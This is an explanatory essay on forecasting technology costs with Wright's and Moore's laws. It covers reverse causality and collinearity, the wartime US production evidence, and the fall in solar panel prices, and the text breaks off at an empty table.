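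Forecasters working in real time have often got production wrong. Alberth cites a 2004 review in which experience-curve projections missed later costs, partly because they assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50 percent a year, would continue. Large energy models have instead underestimated growth. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models that feed into Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. Several scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than is already operating. With that input, even a perfect experience curve would give far too high a cost.

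A government considering a subsidy can use Wright's law to estimate what cost would be with and without the extra deployment. It can't do this with Moore's law, which predicts cost from time alone. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer used Wright's law for this purpose in a 2022 study, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Their cost forecasts are conditional on scenarios for how fast the world installs each technology. Such a forecast can fail because the exponent changes or because the world follows none of the scenarios, and one can't tell which happened from a single later price.

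According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, renewable costs have so far typically stayed within the 95 percent intervals of forecasts made with this family of methods. But these intervals are wide. For solar panels, the approximate formula of Lafond and colleagues gives a ten-year interval from less than a third of the central forecast to more than three times it. A price inside that interval is compatible with a broad range of exponents and with Moore's law.

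In 2013, Nagy and colleagues also published a forecast of the cost of electricity from home solar systems. Using prices from 1977 to 2009, they projected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The ranges show the typical size of past errors and are not confidence limits, so an outcome somewhat outside them would not be very surprising.

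The recent data allow only a rough check. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the average cost of solar electricity in 2022 at 9.7 cents, which is within the forecast range for 2020 but well above the central figure. Their average gives every country the same weight, regardless of how much solar power it has, which probably makes it too high for this comparison. It also includes systems other than home ones, which probably makes it too low, because home systems cost about 50% more than industrial ones. The result is consistent with the range, but it's hard to say how good the central forecast was. The forecast used Moore's law, so its success would not favour Wright's.

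Both laws seem to beat the main alternative, asking experts. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, describes a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*. The study made forecasts for six energy technologies from various past dates and compared them with costs in 2019. One method used structured surveys of experts, and four used models in which cost depends on deployment or on time. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the experience curves did better than the experts.

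### Long histories and uneven growth

Most of the series in these tests are short, and over a few decades a steady yearly rate can be a good approximation even if it's wrong in the long run. The 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential progress for six measures of information technology and found that doubling times had shrunk in all six. Nagy and colleagues then compared possible shapes for the acceleration, including a smooth curve that steepens continuously and two exponentials joined at a break, which is a bend in the sense used here. The version with a break scored better on five of the six measures after a penalty for its extra constants, but the differences were too small to choose between the two.

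The choice between the smooth curve and the broken line matters a great deal for forecasting. The curve reaches infinite performance at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so it must fail at some point. The broken line doesn't show when the next break will come. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011), a personal record of component prices that continued until January 2021, describes "a dramatic slowdown" by the end of the data. A forecaster who had extrapolated the acceleration would have been badly wrong about those components.

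Nagy and colleagues took the 2011 result as a sign that Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's over longer periods. The result does count against a fixed yearly rate of improvement. But it would favour Wright's law only if production growth sped up at the same time and by the amount that law requires, and the 2011 study doesn't include production data.

The newer *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) covers rocket launches, whose growth has been very uneven. It uses costs for 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 to about $3,900. Cumulative payload explains 79 percent of the variation in log cost over the whole period, and calendar time explains 74 percent. Since 2000 the figures are 95 and 91 percent. Wright's law has a slightly larger lead here than usual, but the lead comes from fitting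 past data, so it is weaker evidence than a hindcast would provide.

The exponent changed greatly over time. Each doubling of cumulative payload cut costs by 17 percent during the Cold War and by 44 percent afterwards. Costs stopped falling after the Apollo programme, began to fall again in the early 1990s, and kept falling after 2000 even though annual payload grew only about 4 percent a year until 2019. Faster input growth is therefore a poor explanation for this bend. Terzi and Nicoli point to the arrival of private companies, and their statistical test finds a break in the curve in 2010, the year SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. Cumulative payload also doubled more slowly after the first years of spaceflight, which gave progress elsewhere, such as better electronics and materials, more time to lower costs during each doubling. This may explain part of the steepening.

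Annual payload has grown 31 percent a year since 2020. Terzi and Nicoli ran a hindcast from 2015 across this change. Instead of using actual production, as the earlier studies did, they tested several assumptions about future growth. Assuming that growth would continue at its average rate over the previous thirty years gave the best forecasts, which stayed within the margins of error until 2023. Terzi and Nicoli conclude that the method probably underestimates cost reductions while the industry is speeding up. This underestimate could come from putting too little production growth into Wright's law, but a rising exponent would explain it just as well.

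### What a near tie leaves undecided

In the two largest tests, the laws forecast almost equally well, which is what steady growth would produce whichever law were true. The tests are good evidence that technological progress is fairly predictable while growth continues as before. They don't show which law would still hold if growth changed, because such changes are rare in the data.

Nagy and colleagues make this point by imagining a sudden speed-up in solar panel production, which was doubling about every three years when they wrote. If the doubling time dropped to two years, the exponent of 0.38 given earlier implies that costs would fall by 13.2 percent a year under Wright's law, up from 8.8, and would continue to fall by 8.8 percent under Moore's. If we ignore the delay before cumulative production catches up, the Moore forecast of cost would be 55 percent above the Wright forecast after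 ten years.

That difference is large for anyone planning a power grid, but it's about the size of a typical ten-year forecasting error. To tell the laws apart, researchers would need many technologies whose production growth clearly changed, and Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few. More than a decade later, Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the best method of forecasting "an open question".

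## Why an experience curve does not prove that production lowers cost

The causal claim that faster production growth bends a cost trend implies that cost would have fallen more slowly without the extra production. An experience curve can't establish this on its own, because it would look the same if falling prices attracted buyers and so raised production, or if something else lowered cost while production happened to grow.

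### Cheaper products sell more

People usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling cost can cause production to grow instead of resulting from that growth. Economists call this reverse causality. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, worked out how it affects the measured Wright exponent in the paper that introduced the exogenous trend h.

The argument assumes that price stays proportional to cost and that everything grows at steady rates, so annual and cumulative production both grow at rate g. Cost falls through outside progress and through learning:

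m = h + w × g

Production grows at a rate d because population and incomes rise, and grows faster still because the price falls:

g = d + ε × m

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales that follows a 1 percent fall in price. Solving the two equations together gives

m = (h + w × d) / (1 − ε × w)

g = (d + ε × h) / (1 − ε × w)

An analyst who fits Wright's law to this industry gets the ratio m/g, by Sahal's identity:

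apparent exponent = (h + w × d) / (d + ε × h)

This exponent is higher than the true exponent w if there is any outside progress and ε × w is below 1. Above 1, every price cut would raise sales enough to cause an even larger price cut, and no steady growth rate exists. The table gives four cases.

| Outside progress (h) | True exponent (w) | Demand growth (d) | Elasticity (ε) | Yearly fall in cost (m) | Production growth (g) | Apparent exponent | Apparent learning rate |
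|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 10% | 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.33 | 21% |
| 5% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 4% | 1 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 0.40 | 24% |
| 0% | 0.25 | 4% | 1 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 0.25 | 16% |

In the top row, production has no effect on cost, yet the experience curve is perfectly straight and its learning rate is about the same as for Wright's airplanes. In the second row, buyers ignore the price, so there is no reverse causality, but the false exponent is even higher. The error comes from outside progress. In the bottom row, which has no outside progress, the exponent is right even though buyers respond to price.

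The third row is Nordhaus's own example of a product with some real learning. Suppose a subsidy adds 10 percentage points to the annual growth of its production. Once cumulative production is also growing 10 points faster, an analyst who trusts the apparent exponent of 0.40 expects cost to fall 4 points a year faster. It falls only 2.5 points faster, so the trend bends less than the analyst expected. Nordhaus warns that energy models that select technologies by expected cost will tend to select those with overestimated learning rates.

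Buyers' response to price causes a different problem when outside progress speeds up. Cost falls faster, which makes sales grow faster, so the bend in the cost trend looks like Wright's law at work. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes Clancy's hypothetical industry, in which only outside progress lowers cost. Cost falls 20 percent every two years, and each 20 percent price cut doubles sales. If outside progress doubled its pace, sales would start to double every year, but the experience curve would keep the same slope. The only change to the curve would be a one-time shift that left it 20 percent lower within a few years. Ordinary noise in yearly prices could easily hide that shift, and an analyst who replotted the costs against cumulative production would then wrongly credit the bend to production growth.

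The order of events could show whether production lowers cost. Under Wright's law, production speeds up first and cost falls over the following several years, while in Clancy's industry cost falls first. But companies can obscure this order by cutting prices or building factories in anticipation of demand.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright took care not to call his own result a learning curve. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Thompson also simulated data in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, and buyers responded to price. Experience-curve regressions on these data still showed an effect of experience.

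A lucky discovery that keeps cost below its trend for several years also keeps sales above theirs, so cumulative production rises above its trend while cost is still low. Allowing for a time trend doesn't remove this pattern, because the pattern is in the departures from trend. Disturbances also persist in real data. When Nordhaus fitted a simple learning model to American business, the correlation between one year's error and the next was 0.89.

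To test whether production lowers cost, researchers need production that changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Some economists look for an event that shifts demand but has no other connection with cost, then use only the production growth that the event caused to estimate the effect on cost. A subsidy might qualify, unless the government chose the technology because it already expected the cost to fall.

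### Other reasons for falling cost

Research, larger plants, cheaper materials and ideas from other industries can also lower cost. A regression that leaves them out attributes their effects to production.

Interest rates are one example, because construction makes up most of the cost of a solar or wind farm. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the yearly payment investors require per dollar invested fell by about 1 percent a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020. The trend ended when interest rates rose sharply after 2022. Someone who plotted the cost of renewable electricity against deployment before 2020 would have counted almost all of this fall as learning.

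Research is harder to classify because production may cause it. In chemicals, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found the closest link between experience and cost in products that had their own research projects. They argued that experience leads a firm to expect more production, which makes research into cheaper methods worth paying for. If they are right, faster production growth does lower cost, but only where research follows, and workers may learn little from repetition. The claim that production growth causes bends can therefore still be true if research lowered the cost, but not if cheaper loans did.

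Calendar time can also be a proxy for newer equipment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a 1993 study in which Bahk and Gort followed individual plants and recorded the age of their equipment. Once they accounted for newer machines, the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed. Progress that seemed to come from outside the plants had apparently come with the equipment.

Some of the best evidence for real learning comes from a car assembly plant where few other causes could operate. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied the plant in the first year after a major redesign. As What's New Under the Sun recounts, the plant got no major new technology that year, yet defects per car fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales. The researchers could identify some of the lessons. For example, two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly until staff traced the fault to the shape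 of a moulded piece and adjusted the chemical composition of the plastic. A second group of workers, after a week of training, matched the first group's defect rate on their first full day, so the plant's procedures must have held much of the learning.

The study covered one plant and measured defects rather than cost. Its results make it hard to believe that the true exponent is always zero, but they don't show how much of an industry's progress over decades comes from the same source.

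Omitted causes that lower cost at a steady rate can't bend the cost trend, though leaving them out makes the predicted bend too large. They can be mistaken for the cause of a bend only if their pace changes at about the same time as production growth. This is quite likely in a boom, because a fast-growing market also attracts researchers and investors. Separating their effects from that of production requires yearly records of production, research spending, plant size and input prices from a period when these did not all move together.

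### Cumulative production as a clock

Adding a time trend to the regression should account for progress that production didn't cause, but when cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate, researchers can rarely separate its effect from that of time. This problem, called collinearity, also made the Nordhaus law's forecasts less accurate.

Its cost can be calculated. With n yearly changes in cost and independent noise of size K, the standard error of the exponent in a regression with a time trend is about

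K / (s × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly growth in cumulative production. Without the time trend, the average growth rate helps as well, and s gives way to the square root of s² plus the average squared. For ethylene, with its very steady growth, adding a time trend makes the standard error about 23 times as large. Recovering the lost precision would take some 500 times as many years of data. For solar panels, whose growth was much less even, the standard error only goes up by a factor of about 2.6.

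Published estimates of the experience exponent can change greatly when a time trend is added to the regression. Nordhaus estimated exponents for 34 American industries, first without a time trend and then with one. Without it, only four of the 34 fell in the range Nordhaus considers plausible, between 0 and 0.5. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.009, so an industry's exponent in one regression did not help predict its exponent in the other. These are broad, slow-growing industries, where outside progress probably matters more than it does for a new product. But Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report a similar problem in renewable energy, where Papineau (2006) found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience.

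Analysts often compare yearly changes instead of levels to avoid false relationships between two rising series. Lafond and colleagues admit that comparing changes doesn't help much in their forecasting model. The model has no constant term for progress that is independent of production, so the entire average fall in cost still counts as an effect of production.

More detailed data can help separate the effects of experience and time. In weekly figures from the car plant, one appeared to reduce defects and the other to increase them, but not in the larger set of daily figures. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found that estimates for renewable energy became steadier when they included research spending. The time trend then absorbed the effect of research, while the estimated effect of experience stayed relatively stable.

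Collinearity is a milder objection than reverse causality because it makes the exponent uncertain but doesn't bias it. The objection is weakest after a large change in production growth, which is when the claim about bends matters most. But anything else that happened in those years could also explain a bend.

### Progress without matching production

Some researchers argue that time trends are more reliable than experience curves. In a 2015 study of 13 science-based technologies, Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee found large improvements before anyone sold the technologies, when there was little production to learn from. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Funk attributes most of the rapid improvement to new materials that made better use of the relevant physical effects.

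This is strong evidence that not all progress comes from production, but weaker evidence about what happens after sales begin, because Wright's law only describes costs from the first unit onward. Laboratories may also work harder on a product when they expect a large market. Still, if better materials can lower cost without any sales, a new discovery can bend a trend while production grows as before. Records of research effort that begin before commercial production would help show how often this happens.

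Magee and three colleagues used patents as the input in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. In all 28 areas of technology, a steady yearly rate accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in the logarithm of performance. In nine of them, patent output accounted for less than half. The 2014 working-paper version also reports that Sahal's identity gave poor estimates where patents did not grow exponentially, although performance still improved at a steady rate. In those areas, time accounted for performance better than patent output did.

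But patents are a poor substitute for production data. A worthless patent counts as much as a valuable one, and the number filed depends on the law and company habits. The study had production data only for computer chips, so the failure of patents in nine areas doesn't show that production would have failed too.

The measure of fit can also stay high when a trend bends. If a technology improves 5 percent a year for ten years and then 10 percent a year for another ten, a single straight line still accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the logarithm. All 28 technologies could therefore have passed the 70 percent mark even if their trends had large bends.

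The working paper concludes that Moore's law better describes long-term change across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory. The car plant fits that description well. If the distinction holds generally, production growth would explain bends in the cost of one model of airplane better than bends in the cost of air travel.

### Which technologies have a curve

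A technology that stays expensive rarely finds a mass market, and few people keep long records of its cost and production. What's New Under the Sun points out that the technologies in wide use today therefore tend to be those that got cheaper. Databases of experience curves are even more selective, because they draw on series that earlier researchers thought worth collecting and publishing. A less selective sample might include more cases where costs rose. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that in a study of firms in India by Dosi and colleagues (2017), unit costs in research-intensive sectors tended to rise with experience. The likely reason is that the products got better, which unit cost does not capture.

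Selecting successful products for study makes the typical learning rate look too high, which matters to a government that hopes to make an untried technology cheap by buying a lot of it. This bias weakens the claim about bends less, because it can't by itself make the cost of one product fall faster in the years when its production speeds up. Researchers can avoid the bias by listing technologies at an early stage and following all of them, including those that fail.

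The choice of years also matters. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, by McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, traces the cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006. If the data had ended in the 1960s, coal power would have looked like a success. The construction cost per unit of capacity had been falling since 1902. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity, and by 1960 the average was above 30 percent, so each unit of electricity needed less than a tenth as much coal.

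Then both improvements stopped. Construction costs rose from 1970 to 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. Average efficiency stayed at 32 to 34 percent for about fifty years, partly because the steam cycle in current designs limits efficiency to about 46 percent even before friction and other losses. Raising efficiency from 33 percent to that limit would save only 28 percent of the fuel. But European and Japanese plants kept improving, so the lack of progress in American plants was also an economic choice between cheaper fuel and cheaper plants.

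The price of coal has fluctuated for 130 years with no lasting trend. McNerney and colleagues attribute this to commodity trading, because if a future fall in price were predictable, traders could profit from it, and their trading would move the price at once. The fluctuating price of coal therefore sets a minimum cost for coal-fired electricity, even if plants become cheaper again.

Cumulative production kept rising after 1970, so Wright's law with a fixed exponent fails for coal power. A fixed yearly rate of decline also fails. The case therefore doesn't favor time over production as a predictor of cost, but it does show that regulation, physical limits and fuel prices can bend a cost trend even without a slowdown in production. McNerney and colleagues could see this only because they had separate records for fuel, construction and efficiency, not just the total cost.

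What's New Under the Sun describes an experiment that would answer most of these objections. Researchers would pick technologies at random, greatly increase production of each, and compare their costs with those of technologies left alone. They would raise output at different rates and later cut it to almost nothing, so that cumulative production no longer tracked the passage of time. Nobody has run this experiment deliberately, but the United States came close when it armed itself and its allies in the Second World War.

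## Evidence from military production in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1942 American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold, and over the whole war the United States made roughly two thirds of the military equipment produced by both sides. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer treat this build-up as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes production much as an experimenter would. The army ordered more tanks because of the war, not because tanks had become cheaper, so reverse causality, in which lower costs raise production, should matter less than in an ordinary market. Production rose, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945, which makes it easier to separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time.

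### Orders that did not follow price

An early list of twelve criteria for placing war contracts included price. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated the industrial effort, replaced the list with three criteria: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the products that were hardest to make, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. The following year, a review board wrote that in a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

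Cost still had some influence on orders, since the forces could favour the cheaper of two similar planes and a firm that performed well could hope for more work. Lafond and colleagues argue that this mattered little because most factories were already working near capacity, which left the government few efficient suppliers to switch to. Their argument is more convincing for the choice between planes and ships than for that between two aircraft plants.

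Labour hours for the M-20, the Ford armoured car mentioned earlier, kept falling after production peaked in September 1943, the car's fifth month. Economies of scale alone can't explain why hours continued to fall as output fell. But the decline also fits a calendar trend, so we can't tell from this one car whether experience or time was responsible. To separate the two, Lafond and colleagues needed many products with different production histories.

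### The records and the correction for earlier experience

They assembled three sets of records:

- Labour hours per unit, month by month, in 152 series between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft account for 124 of them, Ford products such as jeeps and tank engines for 23, and ships for five.
- Total unit costs for 523 products, from guns to clothing. Each product has only an early and a late figure, at most three years apart. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
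- Monthly indices of contract prices from January 1942 to August 1945, for the War Department as a whole, its air forces, its service forces and seven branches of the service forces.

Cumulative production has to include what the United States made before the war. The usual correction assumes that earlier production grew steadily, which would be badly wrong for weapons, because American output shrank after the First World War. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"*, instead estimate pre-war output in each category as a proportion of wartime output. American firms built 62,401 aircraft before the war and 296,429 during it, a ratio of 0.21. The ratio is 1.99 for trucks and about 0.01 for tanks, of which the country made only 799 in the First World War and 86,333 in the Second.

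By these ratios, cumulative production during the war grew by little more than half a doubling for trucks, two and a half doublings for aircraft and nearly seven for tanks. Under Wright's law, tank costs should therefore have fallen much more than truck costs, while a common calendar trend would have lowered both equally. The researchers could use contrasts like this to learn something even from products with only two cost figures.

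Some of the ratios are close to guesses. For clothing, the available figures gave a lower bound of 0.41, and the researchers used 1. They applied no correction for earlier experience in their main analysis of labour hours, because their method scales that experience to a plant's own wartime output. It would have assigned the least experience to plants that opened late, even though those plants had the most to learn from others.

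### The main estimates

The regression uses Nordhaus's equation, which splits the fall in cost between an exogenous trend and growth in cumulative production. It estimates one trend and one Wright exponent for each set of records. For contract prices, the researchers dropped the two overlapping totals and the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

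| Records | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth in cumulative production | Wright exponent | Exogenous trend per month | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.26) | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.11 (0 to 0.22) | 0.4% | 54% |

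(The 60 percent gives more weight to products with longer records, so it is not simply 0.4 divided by 0.8.)

These exponents correspond to learning rates of 14, 4 and 7 percent. In the article's abstract, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and exogenous progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". Monthly output had almost no effect once the regression included experience and time, which is consistent with the M-20 results.

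Labour hours fell about eight times as fast as the other two measures. Most of the labour-hour series are for aircraft, which improved unusually quickly, and extra machinery may have saved labour without saving as much money.

### How firm is "half"?

Collinearity is less of a problem in the wartime data. Adding a time trend raises the standard error of the exponent by only a tenth for labour hours and nearly doubles it for contract prices, compared with the 23-fold increase for ethylene. The abstract describes the correlation between production, cumulative production and time as "weak", but this understates the correlation between cumulative production and time, which ranges from 0.59 to 0.86. Lafond and colleagues compare this with correlations above 0.9 in the chemical industry.

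The exponents hardly changed when the researchers let the exogenous trend vary from month to month, by the same amount for all products. They were 0.30 for labour hours, 0.06 for unit costs and 0.17 for contract prices, compared with 0.30, 0.06 and 0.15 in the same regressions with a steady trend.

Those regressions use the level of cost. The table's figures for labour hours and contract prices use monthly changes, which the researchers prefer because in theory a change in experience causes a change in cost. The choice matters a lot for labour hours. With levels, the exogenous trend is only 0.4 percent a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and experience accounts for nearly all of the decline. With monthly changes, but with cumulative production lagged by one month, the exponent drops to 0.11 and the trend rises to 3.6 percent a month, or about 55 percent of the decline.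 Reasonable choices of method therefore put the trend's share between about 6 and 55 percent, a range that includes the one-third estimate.

The contract prices are inconclusive. If each branch is allowed its own trend, the estimated effect of experience disappears, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out the original estimate. The result also depends on guesses about pre-war output. Lafond and colleagues find that an error of a factor of two in these guesses would not change their conclusion, but that the trend would account for the whole decline if the true ratios were twenty times lower than assumed. An error that large in every category seems very unlikely.

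Input prices probably bias the result in the other direction. Wages and material prices rose during the war, which hides some of the gain from experience. Adding a general price index to the regressions changed the results little, but no index matches the particular inputs of 523 products.

The evidence that production experience lowered costs is good, particularly for labour hours. There is also good evidence that experience wasn't the only cause. The even split is a rough summary, because the shares vary with the records and method used.

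### Machines, bombers and plants at capacity

Several studies of single industries found a smaller role for experience. The most famous case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship. American yards built 2,458 of them between December 1941 and December 1944. Rapping (1965) attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning. Thompson (2001) collected better data on the yards' capital. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson found that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, because labour productivity improved mostly through more equipment.

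This is a serious problem for the labour-hours estimates. A crane that halves the labour per ship doesn't halve the cost of the ship, because the crane also costs money. The objection applies less to unit costs and contract prices, which should include equipment, and the exponents for those measures are indeed much smaller.

Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle should be an especially clean test because, as Mishina points out, the bomber was virtually the company's only product and the programme was too short for general technological progress to have much effect. After accounting for capital, Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the cost reductions, partly because productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down. Lafond and colleagues report that this finding does not hold in their larger dataset.

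The B-17 and M-20 results may differ partly because production fell at different stages. Ford never made more than 400 M-20s a month, so it had built at most 2,000 of an eventual 3,773 by the end of September 1943, and cumulative production would still nearly double. A plant that cuts back late has much less to gain from further production. Once it has built 6,000 bombers, making another 100 in a month adds only 1.7 percent to the total. Even with Mishina's simplest exponent of 0.472, labour per bomber should then fall only about 0.8 percent a month, which could look like a complete stop in noisy data. The halt at Boeing is therefore weaker evidence against Wright's law than it first appears, though it is hardly evidence for the law.

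*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) provides the best test of whether orders raised productivity, using data on 61 American aircraft plants and 83 models. It first shows that reverse causality remained a problem during the war. Production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months, which suggests that the government sent orders to plants it expected to deliver. This could also affect the results of Lafond and colleagues, whose labour data come mostly from aircraft plants. They use monthly changes, which removes fixed differences in efficiency between plants but would not remove the bias if the government favoured the plants that were improving fastest.

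To get around this, Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. Military strategy largely determined how many of each type the country needed. If the air force needed more bombers, a bomber line in one plant would get more orders for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same type in all other plants, and used only this predicted demand to estimate the effect on productivity.

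A 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The productivity measure accounts for floor space and the plant's daily operating hours, so longer shifts don't explain the gain. In an appendix to the 2024 version, Ilzetzki repeats the regression without the prediction step and finds a gain of no more than about 0.1 percent. Favouring efficient plants when placing orders would normally make this uncorrected estimate too high, so it can't easily explain why the main estimate is larger.

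After an increase in demand, productivity growth was 60 to 100 percent higher in plants that had used their capacity most heavily at the start of the war than in other plants. Ilzetzki (2024) calls this "learning by necessity" and attributes it to deliberate measures. Plants under pressure introduced better production methods, sent more work to subcontractors and fought absenteeism.

Ilzetzki's results support the claim that demand lowers cost, but they are evidence against a fixed Wright exponent. A boom that fills idle factories would lower cost less than one that strains busy factories, even if both doubled cumulative output the same number of times. The study can't separate the effect of current output from that of accumulated output, because unexpected rises in the two are almost identical. It also gives no estimate of the exogenous share, because comparing production lines with each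 other in the same month removes any progress they had in common.

### What doubling production growth would do

Suppose that cumulative production of some product grows 20 percent a year and its cost falls 10 percent a year, half through experience and half through an exogenous trend. Experience then accounts for 5 percentage points of the decline, which gives an exponent of 0.25 (5 divided by 20). If growth doubles to 40 percent, experience contributes 10 points and the exogenous trend still contributes 5, so cost falls 15 percent a year, which is 1.5 times as fast as before rather than twice as fast.

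The table repeats the calculation for other splits, starting from a cost of $100 and using continuous rates. It assumes that cumulative production changes pace immediately.

| Exogenous share before the change | Yearly fall in cost after growth doubles | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Wright's law alone) | 20.0% | $14 |
| One third (as for labour hours) | 16.7% | $19 |
| One half | 15.0% | $22 |
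| 60 percent (as for unit costs) | 14.0% | $25 |
| All (Moore's law alone) | 10.0% | $37 |

With an even split, production growth would have to triple to make cost fall twice as fast. Halving production growth would slow the yearly fall in cost only from 10 to 7.5 percent. If growth in annual production doubles, growth in cumulative production takes time to catch up, so the yearly fall in cost is 11 percent after one year and 13.8 percent after five.

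The same arithmetic limits how much of a past bend production growth can explain. If cost starts to fall twice as fast when production growth doubles, production growth accounts for half of the acceleration under an even split. The other half must have another cause, such as higher returns or faster outside progress.

But the split depends on how fast production is growing. In the contract price data, cumulative production grew 3.5 percent a month, or about 42 percent a year. In an industry growing 10 percent a year with the same exponent and trend, experience would contribute about 1 percentage point of yearly decline and the exogenous trend nearly 5, or about four fifths of the total. The one-half share applies to American industry during an enormous build-up and shouldn't be used as a constant for other industries.

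### From wartime plants to peacetime industries

The wartime trend probably doesn't carry over to peacetime either. It implies that labour hours fell by about 23 percent a year apart from the effect of experience, far more than most industries could expect from outside progress. The war itself probably caused much of this fall. Aircraft makers moved from nearly handmade production to production lines, and federal research grew very fast. These changes are exogenous only in the narrow sense that they didn't depend on how many units of a particular product a plant had made. Without the war, many would have come later or not at all, so the total effect of wartime demand on cost may well be larger than the part attributed to experience in the regressions.

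Other wartime conditions also make it hard to compare wartime learning with learning in peacetime. Contracts that reimbursed a firm's costs gave it little reason to economise, which may have weakened learning. But aircraft plants were also unusually busy, and if pressure drives learning, there should be less of it in ordinary factories. Ilzetzki found that the median plant's use of its round-the-clock capacity peaked at 52 percent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent before and after the war.

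The military also bought large numbers of nearly fixed designs. It froze the B-17's basic design after Boeing had built 134 of its 6,981 B-17s, and special centres made many later modifications. Peacetime industries keep changing their products, and a new design can make old experience less useful. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studied a commercial aircraft maker whose unit costs did not fall steadily with cumulative production. The maker's experience faded over time, and only part of it carried over to the next generation of aircraft.

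Lafond and colleagues used the wartime data to test whether experience fades. In the best-fitting model for labour hours, a plant keeps only about a third of its experience after a year. This raises the exogenous share from 33 to 46 percent, but the model fits barely better than one without forgetting. If experience does fade, a change in production growth bends the cost trend sooner, because old output counts for less. A sharp fall in production could even make cost rise.

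*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that productivity across American manufacturing, counting capital as well as labour, fell 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, even as munitions became cheaper to make. Both can happen at once because a factory that switches from a familiar car to an unfamiliar bomber loses the benefit of its long experience with the car and starts making the bomber at high cost. A government that forces rapid growth in one product should therefore expect productivity losses elsewhere that don't appear in that product's experience curve.

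Even within the war economy, an average exponent is a poor guide to any one product. Lafond and colleagues fitted separate regressions to the 118 labour-hours series with at least ten observations, and the exponents varied widely. Some of this variation is noise, since the series are short, and three estimates were too extreme to plot. But some is probably real, and the researchers advise using production to lower a product's cost only where that product's own history shows a link between the two. They also cite Searle (1945), who found that the pace of cost reduction in shipbuilding differed more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard.

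## Solar panels: how much of the faster price fall came from faster deployment

Cumulative shipments of solar panels have doubled ten times since the end of 2003, compared with nearly seven doublings for American tanks during the war. Prices also began to fall much faster, as Wright's law predicts when shipments grow faster. But prices also fell more per doubling than before, so faster growth can't be the whole explanation.

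The industry measures quantities of panels by their total power in watts. A panel rated at 400 watts produces 400 watts under a standard test light, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Prices below are per watt. Rates averaged over several years are continuous rates, as in the earlier examples.

### From satellites to 700 gigawatts a year

Satellites were an important early market. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) note in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* that uses on the ground overtook satellites around 1980, when a typical factory made only one megawatt of panels a year. Governments later created much larger markets. Japan began subsidising home systems in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners a high price for their solar electricity for twenty years.

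Two oil companies and four Japanese electronics groups made 72 percent of the world's solar cells in 2001 but 13 percent in 2010, according to *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics* (Pillai, 2015). Chinese manufacturers took their place. Among the 15 specialised firms in Pillai's data, the Chinese share of output rose from 32 percent in 2005 to 82 percent in 2012.

The table shows how many gigawatts of panels the world added in selected years. The first two figures are world production inferred from Pillai's data. The rest are installations from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by IEA PVPS, an International Energy Agency programme.

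| Year | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
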